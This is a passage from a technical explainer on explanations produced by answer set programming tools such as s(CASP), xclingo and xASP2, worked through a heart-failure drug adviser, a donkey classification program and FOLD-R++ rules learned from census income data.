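Line 13 is also stricter than the guideline sentence quoted in the code, which warns against routinely combining all three drugs. Chen and colleagues encoded it that way in 2016, blocking each drug only if the program recommended the other two, but the later code declares each pair incompatible. Another guideline sentence in the same file lists ACE inhibitors and aldosterone antagonists together as drugs to combine with diuretics. A physician would need the guideline itself to notice that the code differs from it.

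Lines 18 and 19 concern global constraints, which are rules without a head that forbid their literals from holding together. Arias and colleagues give the example of Bob, who goes to the opera on any day he doesn't stay at home and always stays at home on Monday. When queried for the days Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) returns any day except Monday. They then add a constraint that Bob can't go on a day when his friend brings her baby, and a fact that she brings the baby on Tuesday. The answer now excludes Tuesday too, and the tree gets a second part, which shows that the constraint holds on Tuesday because Bob is not at the opera and on other days because there is no baby.

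The adviser's tree gives only the number of a constraint, without such detail. s(CASP) also adds some constraints of its own, for example that a drug can't be both contraindicated and explicitly not contraindicated. Passing these means the conclusions don't contradict one another, but it isn't evidence that the treatment is safe.

The tree also can't show where the guideline is out of date. The American Heart Association's *Heart Failure (HF)* (2026) defines a quality-of-care measure, the share of eligible patients who take an ACE inhibitor, an ARB or an ARNI. ARNIs, a newer type of drug, are not among the treatments that Chen and colleagues list for the adviser, so its tree can't mention them. The measure also includes patients with an ejection fraction of exactly 40%, whom the adviser's threshold excludes.

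### What each level of detail hides

The complete tree for a query contains many auxiliary literals that s(CASP) generates internally. Arias and colleagues therefore offer three levels of detail and a `neg` option that works with the first two.

| Setting | What it prints | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| `short` | Literals that the programmer selected for display | All other steps |
| `mid` | Also the program's other positive and explicitly negated literals | Unselected `not` literals and auxiliary steps |
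| `short` or `mid` with `neg` | Also the `not` versions of the literals on display | Auxiliary steps, `forall` tests and built-in operations such as comparisons |
| `long` | The complete tree | Only the repeated proofs of literals already proved |

The English version of `short` also prints any literal for which the programmer has written a sentence.

Without `neg`, lines 6 to 8 of the ACE-inhibitor tree can disappear, unless the programmer selected them separately. The remaining tree looks like a rule without exceptions, in which the program recommends the drug because the patient is in stage C and has a reduced ejection fraction. A reader couldn't tell that the recommendation depends on a check for angioedema. The comparison with 0.4 appears only at the `long` level.

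The programmer's choice of which literals to display can leave out a check even when the tree includes negated literals. In SWI-Prolog's version, a physician can enter a contraindication for an individual patient, and a general rule then applies it. The list of literals to display includes the absence of a contraindication, but not the failed search for one entered by hand. The reasons under "no evidence of danger" can therefore look complete at the `short` level even though one is missing.

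Even the `long` explanation omits some reasons that hold. Peter's corrective lens is missing from the branch against surgery at every level of detail because s(CASP) never used it there.

### The cost of a tree

Arias and colleagues found that the ACE-inhibitor query takes 340 milliseconds without a justification. Printing the short tree in plain text adds about 6% to that time, and printing the complete tree in English as a web page adds the largest increase, 15%. Most of the extra work is in the printing, because the search has already produced the proof.

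They also ran the adviser with xclingo, a tool that explains complete answer sets. The program has 1,024 of them for this query, because each can include or leave out treatments unrelated to ACE inhibitors. xclingo had to process them all and took 1 minute 53 seconds, while s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds to produce one partial answer set and its tree.

However, xclingo justified the selected and discarded treatments in every answer set, while s(CASP) justified one choice once. The result shows how much time a physician with one question saves by not computing the other justifications, but it doesn't show that s(CASP) would be faster at explaining all 1,024 answer sets. Unlike s(CASP)'s output, xclingo's also contained no justifications for negated literals.

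### "There is no evidence that"

In the English tree, line 8 reads "there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant or planning to get pregnant". s(CASP) puts "there is no evidence that" in front of any literal that it negates by failure. The line would therefore read the same for Anna, who had a negative pregnancy test yesterday, and for Beth, who has the same heart condition but whom nobody has asked about pregnancy.

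The record format in SWI-Prolog's version has an entry for pregnancy, `case_evidence(pregnancy)`, but none for the absence of pregnancy. The clinic therefore enters nothing for either woman, and s(CASP) prints the same line for both. A physician who reads that line as a test result would be right about Anna but could be dangerously wrong about Beth.

A logic program can represent the difference between failing to conclude p and concluding that p is false. s(CASP) accepts explicit negation, written with a minus sign, so `-pregnancy` means the program has positive grounds for saying that the patient is not pregnant. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) include this distinction in their discussion of what trustworthy AI needs, in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. But s(CASP) can print `-pregnancy` only if someone has supplied that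 fact or written a rule that derives it.

Chen and colleagues had considered both ways of writing a contraindication.

```
aggressive:    contraindication(C) :- dangers(C).
conservative:  contraindication(C) :- not -dangers(C).
```

The aggressive pattern treats a drug as safe to recommend unless the program can prove a danger, while the conservative pattern requires the program to prove that there is no danger. Chen and colleagues used the aggressive pattern for ACE inhibitors. The table shows what each pattern would do if the record could also contain `-pregnancy`.

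| Patient | Record | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | `pregnancy` | Withholds the drug | Withholds the drug |
| Anna, tested | `-pregnancy` | Allows it: "there is no evidence that" | Allows it: "it is not the case that" |
| Beth, not asked | nothing | Allows it: "there is no evidence that" | Withholds the drug |

A better record would not separate Anna from Beth in the aggressive tree, because the rule does not test for `-pregnancy`. The conservative rule does separate them, but it rules out a useful drug whenever somebody leaves a field blank. In Chen and colleagues' own example, the program's answer for a woman of 78 includes `not pregnancy` only because it found no pregnancy in her record, though a reader would naturally suppose that it took her age into account. Chen and colleagues point out that her age could provide a definite proof, which would need an additional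 rule.

Chen and colleagues also describe running the adviser in abductive mode, in which s(CASP)'s predecessor searches for missing facts that would make a recommendation follow. In their example, a physician asks about combining hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate for a patient with a sparse record. The answer includes a history of standard earlier drug therapy, which was not in the record, so the physician can check whether the patient had it. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* (Chen, Salazar and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the same method when a physician's prescription departs from the guideline, to list the conditions that would have to hold for that prescription to apply.

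Some programs fill in missing patient information. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (Gemou and Lamprou, 2025) presents McCoy, which diagnoses diseases using rules that a language model extracted from medical texts. McCoy may add unrecorded symptoms to a patient's case, but each addition carries a penalty, which favors diagnoses that need few additions. It must also return at least one diagnosis.

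McCoy can also infer one symptom from another, much as MYCIN inferred that J. Smith had received no corticosteroids. In the printed tree for a chickenpox diagnosis, McCoy infers the patient's high fever from a mild fever, and the mild fever from a loss of appetite.

### Turning trees into sentences

s(CASP) writes its English from fixed templates. It prints `:-` as "because", a comma as "and", and an explicit negation as "it is not the case that". Without further help, the result is stilted, as in "'opera' holds (for A)". The programmer can therefore attach a sentence to each literal, with slots for the values.

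The same literal always produces the same sentence, but the solver can't check that the two have the same meaning. The adviser's template for `pregnancy` adds "or planning to get pregnant". If a clinic records pregnancies but never asks about plans, the sentence still covers plans, even though nobody collected evidence about them. Another template by Arias and colleagues turns `not home(D)` into a statement that Bob does not stay at home. It omits "there is no evidence that", so the reader can't see that the statement rests on a failed proof.

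Someone also has to write these sentences. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) notes that putting logical formulas into words with templates takes manual work, while a language model is more flexible but may introduce errors. Eiter and colleagues mention preliminary work from 2024 in which a language model interprets the user's question and then translates the solver's explanation into ordinary language.

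One risk is that the model leaves something out. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2024) analyse a set of business rules in advance to find the patterns of reasoning the rules can produce, and generate fluent templates for them. They report that the resulting explanations are comparable in quality to those of language models. They say a language model's explanations may have "critical omissions", whereas theirs are guaranteed to translate the reasoning correctly and completely, though this does not guarantee that the rules themselves are correct.

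How much a language model omits depends partly on its input. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) tests explanations of why an optimization program can't grant a user's request. In one example, a language model mentioned three of the eight reasons when given a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and all eight when given a graph of the reasons. Across the tests, the graph improved completeness by 20%. The explanations were longer but about as readable. This suggests giving a model the whole proof tree rather than just a list of its literals, although the experiment did not use proof trees.

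A rewording can also include every line of the tree and still change what some of them mean. Suppose a model condensed the adviser's tree to this: "ACE inhibitors suit this patient, who has a weakened heart, is not pregnant and has never had angioedema. ARBs were ruled out." The summary is easier to read than the tree, but it turns the lack of any record of pregnancy or angioedema into medical findings, and an assumption about ARBs into a decision about the patient. Counting the reasons in the summary would not reveal these changes.

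*ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments built from rules, uses templates to produce the explanation trace and a language model to answer follow-up questions in a separate chat. The user can see which words came from the model. The model can also draft a new fact or rule from a plain-English request. The user sees the exact formal version before the tool applies it, and the logic engine then computes the consequences. If the model is unavailable, the user loses the chat but still has the trace.

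## One conclusion explained by several answer-set tools

The heart-failure adviser has two rules that form a loop, since each applies only when the other fails. This loop let s(CASP) assume what its proof needed. Eiter and colleagues compare explanation tools on a smaller program that has the same kind of loop and is inspired by the Grimms' tale of the Bremen Town Musicians.

```
R1  sold(D)     :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D).
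R2  musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).
R3  old(D)      :- donkey(D), age(D,A), A > 10.
F1  donkey(d).
F2  age(d,25).
```

In the example program, the manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. As a classifier, the program labels each donkey either sold or musician.

### Two classifications from the same facts

The facts and R3 make the donkey `d` old in every answer set, so answer sets can differ only in whether they contain `sold(d)` and `musician(d)`. The table applies the test for answer sets to each combination.

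| The candidate contains | Rules the test deletes | What the other rules yield | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sold(d)` only | R2 | `sold(d)` | Yes |
| `musician(d)` only | R1 | `musician(d)` | Yes |
| Both | R1 and R2 | Neither | No |
| Neither | None | Both | No |

The program therefore has two answer sets, and the donkey's recorded age is 25 in both. Suppose a solver returns the one with the sale, and the manager asks why `sold(d)` holds.

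### Support without the exception

xclingo answers with the positive conditions of the rules.

```
sold(d)            R1
├─ donkey(d)       F1
└─ old(d)          R3
   ├─ donkey(d)    F1
   └─ age(d,25)    F2
```

The current version of xclingo takes this from a support graph, which *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) defines for a whole answer set. Each atom in the answer set is a node and carries the label of one rule that has the atom in its head and whose whole body holds. Arrows lead to the atom from the positive literals in that body. No two atoms may share a label, and a support graph without cycles counts as an explanation. R1 can label `sold(d)` only because `not musician(d)` holds, but the graph has no node or arrow for that condition.

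The omission of negative conditions is deliberate. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) gives the example of a light that is still off after twenty time steps. A complete account of the negative conditions would list every combination of actions that could have changed the light and didn't happen.

The first version of xclingo used an older theory, causal justifications, which also leaves out negated literals. The theory gives each conclusion an algebraic value, in which `*` joins causes that act together, `+` separates alternative causes, and `·` marks the application of a rule. The sale has the value (F1 * F2) · R3 · R1, meaning that the two facts together lead to R3 and then to R1. Fandinno and Schulz defend leaving out negated literals by arguing that if Suzy pulls the trigger and Billy dies, it would be odd to add that he died because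 the gunpowder wasn't wet.

They also give a case where the missing condition matters. A drug in James Bond's drink paralyses him unless he has had an antidote, which he gets every day except on holidays. On a holiday, the causal justification traces the paralysis to the drug but omits the holiday, although the drug would have been harmless on any other day. An extended version of the theory includes the holiday. The donkey's tree also omits a condition, so a manager who relied on it could conclude that the program sells every old donkey.

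### The exception as an assumption

xASP2 includes the exception in its graph and marks it as an assumption.

```
sold(d)               R1
├─ donkey(d)          fact
├─ old(d)             R3
│  ├─ donkey(d)       fact
│  └─ age(d,25)       fact
└─ not musician(d)    assumed
```

This output derives from the off-line justifications of Pontelli and colleagues, called off-line because they explain a finished answer set rather than a computation in progress. Their definition uses the well-founded model, which assigns true or false to as many atoms as possible without guessing. Atoms that are true in this model belong to every answer set, those that are false belong to none, and the rest are undefined. In the donkey program, `old(d)` is true, while `sold(d)` and `musician(d)` are undefined.

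An off-line justification is a graph of atoms, each marked true or false. It chains together Pontelli and colleagues' one-step explanations: the body of one firing rule for a true atom, or a minimal set of reasons that blocks every rule for a false one. It also follows these rules:

- A fact leads to an end node marked ⊤.
- A false atom that no rule concludes leads to an end node marked ⊥.
- An assumed atom leads to an end node marked "assume".
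- No true atom may depend on itself through positive links alone.

We may assume an atom is false in the graph only if it is false in the answer set, undefined in the well-founded model, and negated somewhere in the program. The assumptions must also be sufficient, meaning that if we delete every rule that concludes an assumed atom, the well-founded model of the remaining program is the answer set we want to explain. Assuming that the donkey is not a musician is sufficient, because without R2 nothing can block R1.

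Some programs allow several sets of assumptions. *exp(ASPc)* (2021), an earlier system in the same line, drops an assumption if it follows from the others. In *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) define xASP2's explanations to use a minimal set of assumptions and to avoid assuming the atom the user asked about if there is another way. There is no other way for the donkey, so if the manager asks why `musician(d)` is false, the explanation consists of the assumption that it is false.

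### The conclusion among its own reasons

s(CASP) tries to prove the exception false, using a dual rule made from R2: a donkey is not a musician if the manager sells it.

```
sold(d)               R1
├─ donkey(d)          fact
├─ old(d)             R3
│  ├─ donkey(d)       already proved
│  └─ age(d,25)       fact
└─ not musician(d)    dual of R2
   ├─ donkey(d)       already proved
   └─ sold(d)         assumed
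```

The last line assumes the conclusion at the root. Such a circle would be an error if it contained no negation. Neither atom follows from `p :- q` and `q :- p` alone, because each has only the other to support it. The donkey's circle passes through two negations, so the sale rules out the one thing that could have prevented it. The sale is therefore consistent with the rules, but the circle doesn't give an independent reason for it.

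The same method also proves the opposite classification. Here is the tree for `musician(d)`.

```
musician(d)           R2
├─ donkey(d)          fact
└─ not sold(d)        dual of R1
   ├─ donkey(d)       already proved
   ├─ old(d)          R3
   │  ├─ donkey(d)    already proved
   │  └─ age(d,25)    fact
   └─ musician(d)     assumed
```

Each tree is correct for its own answer set. The donkey's age appears in both, but it is in the second only because the dual repeats the earlier literals of R1. A reader could mistake it there for a reason for a career in music.

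Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, treat the circle as a dispute. Their example is the program about Peter's eyes, in a version where his doctor intended laser surgery and wants to know why the program recommends a lens. Their method, LABAS justification, is named after assumption-based argumentation and has four parts:

1. An argument for a literal is a tree of rule applications whose leaves are facts or negated literals.
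2. An argument that concludes p attacks every argument with `not p` among its leaves.
3. An attack tree starts with an argument for the literal in question. Below each argument that succeeds in the answer set, it places all the attackers. Below each argument that fails, it places one successful attacker.
4. The LABAS justification flattens this tree into a graph of literals, joined by support and attack links. It keeps the conclusions, facts and negated literals and drops the steps between them.

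The argument for `sold(d)` uses `donkey(d)`, `age(d,25)` and `not musician(d)`, and the argument for `musician(d)` uses `donkey(d)` and `not sold(d)`. The two arguments attack each other, so the attack tree alternates between them forever, while the flattened graph forms a cycle.

```
donkey(d), age(d,25), not musician(d)  support  sold(d)
sold(d)        attacks            not sold(d)
not sold(d)    fails to support   musician(d)
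musician(d)    fails to attack    not musician(d)
```

For the other answer set, the same two arguments attack each other with the opposite result. The graph also leaves out `old(d)` because it is an intermediate step. The manager can see that the donkey's age supports the sale, but not that the program first classed the donkey as old.

| Tool or method | What it does with `not musician(d)` | What the manager might wrongly infer |
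|---|---|---|
| xclingo | Omits it | The program sells every old donkey |
| xASP2 | Marks it as assumed | Somebody supplied the assumption as data |
| s(CASP) | Derives it from the assumed sale | The sale has a proof that doesn't depend on itself |
| LABAS | Traces it back to the sale | The case for selling was stronger than the case for music |

### What decides between the answer sets

Each of these explanations shows that the sale has support within the answer set that contains it, but none shows why the solver returned that answer set instead of the other. The donkey's age matters because R1 can't fire for a donkey of ten or younger, which the program always classes as a musician. For an older donkey, age makes a sale possible but doesn't guarantee one.

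Eiter and colleagues then add a constraint that does settle it.

```
:- musician(D), age(D,A), A > 21.
```

A new constraint forbids any donkey over 21 from being a musician, so only the answer set with the sale remains. The manager now has a reason why this donkey couldn't have been a musician, but xclingo's tree stays the same because a constraint has no head and so can't label any atom. Eiter and colleagues' contrastive explanation does include the constraint as the reason the donkey couldn't be a musician.

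xASP2 can use the constraint too. By Alviano and colleagues' definition, `not musician(d)` now follows from the constraint and the donkey's age, so the graph no longer needs an assumption. Here the disappearance of the assumption reflects a real change, from a free choice to a forced one.

An assumption doesn't prove that the program has a second answer set, though. Fandinno and Schulz give this example:

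```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
s :- p, not s.
```

The last rule eliminates every answer set that contains `p`, leaving only `{q}`. But the well-founded model still leaves `p` undefined, so an off-line justification of `q` assumes that `p` is false. To check whether the program allowed another classification, a user can ask the solver for a second answer set.

### Why stratified classifiers escape

A stratified program, such as those that FOLD-R++ learns, has only one answer set, so there is no need to explain why the solver chose it over another. The well-founded model leaves no atom undefined, so off-line justifications need no assumptions. In the justification for Tweety, the branch for the exception ends at ⊥.

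The same holds for a program translated from a decision tree, which sends each case down one path. *Explainable Machine Larning for liver transplantation* (2021) describes such a translation, with text annotations that xclingo uses to explain each result. But a tool that leaves out conditions still does so when the program is stratified. For example, a support graph for `fly(tweety)` contains `bird(tweety)` but doesn't show that the rule has exceptions.

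A trace can also lose a detail that appears only inside a test. Atzmueller, Güven and Seipel (2019), in *Towards Generating Explanations for ASP-Based Link Analysis using Declarative Program Transformations*, predict which people in a network will interact next. For every rule in their program, they add another that records when it fires. In a small stratified example, the program predicts a link between persons 1 and 3 because exactly one person has already interacted with both. The explanation includes that count and the check that 1 and 3 have no link yet. It leaves out that the shared contact is person 2, because the recording rule keeps only variables from the head and the positive conditions.

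### One conclusion with 1,024 justifications

A conclusion can have many explanations even within a single answer set, as Fandinno and Schulz show with a program that contains no negation.

```
p1 :- q1.            p1 :- u1.
pi :- p(i-1), qi.    pi :- p(i-1), ui.     for i = 2, ..., n
qi.                  ui.                   for i = 1, ..., n
```

We can read the program as an application with n stages, where the applicant may pass each stage with either of two documents and has submitted both. The first atom, `p1`, has two justifications. A justification of a later stage combines either of that stage's documents with any justification of the stage before, so the number doubles with each stage, and the last atom, `pn`, has 2ⁿ justifications. For n = 10, the program has 20 rules and 20 facts, and `p10` has 1,024 justifications. For n = 20, `p20` has more than a million.

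Each of the 1,024 trees lists ten documents, one for each stage. Withdrawing `q3` alone wouldn't make the application fail, because `u3` also passes stage 3, but an applicant shown a tree with `q3` might think it would. Withdrawing both would make it fail, but the tree doesn't show this because it omits `u3`. The tree is a sufficient reason for the result, but it doesn't show which of the two documents mattered more.

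The choice can matter more when an explanation seems to assign responsibility. Cabalar and Muñiz describe a chain of firing squads, each with a captain and two riflemen. Both riflemen fire when their captain signals, and a shot from either is enough to make the next captain signal. With ten squads, the prisoner's death again has 1,024 explanations. Each includes only one rifleman per squad, although all twenty fired.

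For the application, one formula can hold all the alternatives:

(q1 + u1) * (q2 + u2) * ... * (q10 + u10)

The formula mentions twenty facts instead of ten and shows that every stage has a substitute. Fandinno and Schulz point out that such a formula is compact but not minimal, so it loses some of the brevity people want from an explanation. xclingo lets the user request one, several or all explanations. In an example from Cabalar and colleagues, it prints two separate trees for a light that is off, one showing that something broke the bulb and the other that a switch was open from the start.

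Including negative conditions further increases the number of alternative explanations. Fandinno and Schulz describe a light that two switches turn on and two others turn off. One time step after the light comes on, it has six off-line justifications for still being on, depending on which unpressed switch each graph includes at each step. It has only one causal justification, because causal justifications leave out the unpressed switches. This reduction is the best argument for xclingo's omission of negative conditions, but it applies to conditions that hold by default, whereas in the donkey program the omitted condition is the only alternative to the sale.

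### Choice rules, disjunction and aggregates

Programmers often write a choice more directly than R1 and R2 do. A choice rule can require exactly one of the two classes:

```
{sold(D); musician(D)} = 1 :- donkey(D).
```

A disjunctive rule has alternatives in its head, such as "sold or musician". An aggregate computes a value over a set, such as the number of musicians, which a constraint could limit to one. Eiter and colleagues list which tools accept these features as of 2026.

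| Tool | Choice rules | Disjunction | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABAS | No | No | No |
| s(CASP) | No | No | No |
| UCOREXPLAIN | Yes | No | No |
| xclingo | Yes | Yes | No |
| xASP2 | Yes | No | Yes |

UCOREXPLAIN looks for a preferred set of rules from which simple steps derive the literal. xASP2 supports only aggregates that are stratified, don't contain `not`, and have a single atom as their condition. Its choice rules can have at most a simple condition, such as a range of numbers. DWASP handles all three features, but it is a debugging tool that finds rules responsible for a missing answer set, so it doesn't directly explain a classification.

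Disjunction also allows a set of atoms to have a support graph without being an answer set. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that without disjunction, a set of atoms that satisfies the rules has an explanation exactly when it is an answer set. With the two rules "a or b" and "a or c", the set `{a, b}` has an explanation but isn't an answer set, because `a` alone satisfies both rules. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses the same definition of an explanation to study such sets.

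How a programmer writes the choice also affects the explanation. Eiter and colleagues replace R1 and R2 with the disjunctive rule and a constraint against selling a donkey that isn't old. The two answer sets stay the same, but the only positive condition supporting `sold(d)` is now `donkey(d)`. The support no longer includes the donkey's age, which xclingo's first tree gave as a reason for the sale.

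When the choice rule replaces the disjunctive one, xASP2 no longer needs an assumption either. By Alviano and colleagues' definition, the choice rule supports the sale, which then makes `musician(d)` false. The manager still has a free choice, but the graph no longer marks it with an assumption node, so readers can tell only from the choice rule that the donkey could have been a musician.

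## An income prediction from rules learned by FOLD-R++

Unlike the donkey program, the stratified programs that FOLD-R++ learns don't present a choice between answer sets. They raise a different difficulty, which is that no author can explain what a condition was for, because the algorithm selected each one for how well it separated the training examples.

Wang and Gupta demonstrate the algorithm on *Adult* (1996), a UCI Machine Learning Repository data set that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census. They use 32,561 of its records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The learned rules assign only the label `=<50k`, and everyone they don't cover gets the other label. *Retiring Adult* (2021), a study of this data set and its successors, reports that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000 and that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile, so `=<50k` doesn't mean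 poor. Below, "low earner" means anyone who earned $50,000 or less.

### How the learner builds a rule

The plan comes from *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), which introduced the first FOLD algorithm. To find the exceptions to a default, FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and calls itself. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022), a paper about FOLD-R++'s successor, gives the procedure that both algorithms share. In the simplified version below, P holds the positive examples and N the negative ones.

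```
 1  learn_rules(P, N):
 2    rules = empty list
 3    while P is not empty:
 4      rule = learn_one(P, N)
 5      if rule covers nothing in P: leave the loop
 6      remove from P the examples that rule covers
 7      add rule to rules
 8    return rules
 9
10  learn_one(P, N):
11    start a rule with an empty body
12    repeat:
13      add the literal with the highest information gain
14      keep only the examples in P and N that satisfy the body
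15    until size of N <= ratio * size of P
16    exceptions = learn_rules(N, P)
17    add "not ab..." to the body for each exception
18    return rule
```

Line 13 needs a measure of how well a literal separates the examples, which is information gain. If a share p of a group is positive, the group's entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 when half the group is positive and 0 when all or none of it is. A literal splits the examples into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Its information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups, weighted by their size.

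Line 15 stops the search once the negatives that still satisfy the rule's body are few enough to treat as exceptions. By default, the limit is a ratio of 0.5, or one negative for every two positives. Line 16 then swaps the positives and negatives, so that the learner learns rules for the negatives. If the learner runs out of useful literals before reaching the limit, it returns the rule without exceptions.

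We can follow the steps on the bird program with four animals, including Woody, the bird that the earlier version left out. Tweety and Woody fly, while Polly the penguin and Kitty the cat don't. The entropy of this even mixture is 1. The literal `bird(X)` holds for Tweety, Woody and Polly but not for Kitty, which leaves an average entropy of 0.69 and gives a gain of 0.31. The rule now covers two positives and one negative, Polly. That meets the ratio, so the learner stops adding conditions. It then swaps the positive and negative sets and looks for a literal that holds for Polly but not for Tweety or Woody. It finds `penguin(X)`, which becomes the body of `ab0`. The finished rule covers both fliers, so P is empty and learning ends.

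The literal `not penguin(X)` would have scored exactly the same 0.31, because it also keeps both fliers and one negative. The learner replaces its best literal only when it finds a better one, so the order of the columns settles the tie. If the penguin column came first, the program would be this:

```
fly(X) :- not penguin(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- cat(X).
```

Both programs classify the four animals correctly, but the reasons in Tweety's proof tree would now be that Tweety is not a penguin and not a cat. The two programs would also classify a dog differently.

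### Person 30

On one train-test split of the census data, FOLD-R++ learned thirteen rules. Five predict `=<50k`, and eight define the exceptions `ab1` to `ab8`. The outline below describes in words the parts relevant to one person, omitting the numerical cutoffs.

```
Rule 1   =<50k  if  not married, not ab4, not ab5
Rule 2   =<50k  if  education and capital gain are low enough,
                    not ab6, not ab8
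ab4             if  capital gain is high enough,
                    not ab1, not ab2, not ab3
ab5             if  conditions that include age and education
ab6             if  not married
ab8             if  conditions that include a range of capital loss
```

Person 30 is unmarried and 18 years old, has an education level of 7 (eleventh grade) and has no capital gain, meaning no profit from selling assets such as shares. Wang and Gupta pass the rules and this record to s(CASP), which proves the label from rule 1. The proof has this structure:

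```
=<50k                            YES   by rule 1
├─ not married                   YES   record has another status
├─ not ab4                       YES   ab4 fails
│  └─ high capital gain          NO    gain is 0
└─ not ab5                       YES   ab5 fails
   └─ age and education          NO    aged 18, level 7
```

The exception `ab4` fails at its first literal, so s(CASP) does not evaluate `ab1`, `ab2` or `ab3`. These are exceptions to `ab4`. If any of them holds, `ab4` fails and rule 1 still applies. Both `ab1` and `ab2` hold for person 30, so `ab4` fails for three separate reasons, but the tree contains only the one that s(CASP) reached first. A reader could easily think that the missing capital gain is all that keeps the exception from applying.

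The FOLD-R++ software has a second format that shows such gaps. According to the documentation on Socket's *fold r pp* page, an `explain` function tags every literal in a rule with T for true, F for false or U for unnecessary to evaluate. In that format, `ab1` to `ab3` would be tagged U, so the reader would know that the program had not evaluated them.

In the outline, "married" means that the rule tests for the census value `Married-civ-spouse`, a marriage to a civilian. *uci census codebook*, the data set's original documentation, lists separate values for people whose spouse is absent and for people married to a member of the armed forces. A soldier's wife therefore satisfies `not married`, so Wang and Gupta's translation of the condition as "unmarried people" is wrong for her, though it is close enough for most records.

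An English rendering can omit the condition altogether. In an example on the Socket page, s(CASP) explains why a passenger on the *Titanic* died, and the English lines give two reasons: the passenger paid 7.8292 for the ticket and was 34.5 years old. Both reasons came from checks for exceptions. The main condition, `not sex(0,female)`, appears in the list of literals under the tree, but the English lines omit negated literals, as the heart-failure adviser's shorter trees do. The same display would leave out person 30's marital status.

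### An exception that the order of learning produced

Person 30's education and capital gain are low enough for rule 2 to give the same label, but the exception `ab6`, which holds for anyone who is unmarried, blocks the rule. Read alone, this exception makes being unmarried look like evidence of a higher income, even though being unmarried is the main evidence for a lower income in rule 1.

The contradiction comes from line 6 of the learner. After finding rule 1, FOLD-R++ removes from P the low earners that the rule covers, but it leaves N unchanged. We can illustrate this with invented numbers for people with little education and little capital gain.

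| | Low earners | Higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried | 400 | 20 |
| Married | 200 | 60 |

Suppose rule 1 covers all 420 unmarried people. The learner removes the 400 low earners among them but keeps all 80 higher earners in the table, including the 20 that rule 1 mislabelled. It therefore builds rule 2 from 200 positives, all of them married, and 80 negatives. This meets the ratio, so the learner swaps the sets and looks for literals that pick out the higher earners. "Unmarried" holds for 20 of the 80 higher earners and none of the 200 remaining low earners, so it becomes an exception with no errors on the remaining examples, even though 400 of the 420 unmarried people in the full table are low earners.

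Deleting the exception `not ab6` from rule 2 would change no prediction in the thirteen-rule program, because rule 1 already gives the label to any unmarried person who meets rule 2's other conditions. The 20 higher earners in the table are mislabelled with or without the exception.

The FOLD-SE paper prints a nine-rule program that FOLD-R++ learned from a different split of the same data. Here are its first six rules in shortened notation, where `low` stands for the label `<=50K`. The other three define `ab4` to `ab6`, which matter only for married people.

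```
A1  low :- not married, not ab3.
A2  low :- married, education =< 12, gain =< 5013,
           not ab5, not ab6.
A3  low :- farming_or_fishing, self_employed,
           education > 12, gain > 5013.
A4  ab1 :- not local_government, gain =< 7978, education =< 10.
A5  ab2 :- gain > 27828, gain =< 34095.
A6  ab3 :- gain > 6849, age > 20, not ab1, not ab2.
```

A2 requires the person to be married. In the thirteen-rule program, rule 2 requires that `ab6` fail, which happens exactly when the person is married, so the two conditions are logically equivalent. But for an unmarried person, the trace of A2 would show a missing condition, while the trace of rule 2 shows that an exception applied. The exception only limits the rule to married people, but a reader is likely to take it as a discovery about unmarried people.

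### A survey weight among the reasons

Rule 5 in the thirteen-rule program tests a column called `fnlwgt`. Someone reading a proof tree could not guess what this name means. It stands for "final weight", according to the codebook. A survey reaches some groups more often than others, so the Census Bureau weighted each record to make the totals match its population estimates. It adjusted the weights for each state and by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin.

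The weight therefore describes how a record represents other people. The UCI KDD Archive's *Census-Income Database* (2000), a related data set with surveys from 1994 and 1995, has a similar column that gives the number of people each record represents. Its documentation says that analysts need this column to draw conclusions about the population, but that classifiers should not use it.

FOLD-R++ cannot distinguish such a column from the others. It computes the information gain of every candidate literal, and a cutoff on the weight happened to best separate some group of leftover examples. If a person gets the label from rule 5, each step in the proof is still valid. But according to the codebook, similar people have similar weights only within one state, so two people with the same age, job and schooling could get different labels because they live in different places.

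The weight could also carry information about race or sex, so either could influence a prediction even when the trace lists only `fnlwgt` and a number.

Still, the rule names the column, so anyone who looks up the column can see the problem and retrain the program without it. A classifier that spread the column's influence over thousands of numerical parameters would not identify it this way.

### When another rule fires

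An exception blocks the rule that lists it, while the label may follow from some other rule. Take an unmarried, self-employed farmer aged 35 with a bachelor's degree, which is education level 13, and a capital gain of $7,000. The exception `ab3` holds:

- The gain is above 6,849 and the farmer is over 20.
- `ab1` fails because it requires an education level of 10 or less.
- `ab2` fails because it requires a gain above 27,828.

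This blocks A1, and A2 fails because the farmer isn't married. But A3 applies, since it covers self-employed farmers with a level above 12 and a gain above 5,013. The program therefore labels the farmer a low earner, while a reader who stopped at "exception ab3 holds" would have predicted the opposite.

The proof from A3 can also mislead, because it lists a high level of education and a large capital gain as conditions for a low income. The algorithm learned A3 only after removing the low earners covered by A1 and A2, so these conditions describe the few who were left. Among the test records, A3 covers one person, while A1 covers 3,428 and A2 covers 1,999.

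Exceptions to exceptions can also leave a label unchanged. If person 30 had a capital gain of $10,000, the first condition of `ab3` would hold, but the second would fail because person 30 is not over 20, so A1 would still fire.

### What the other label requires

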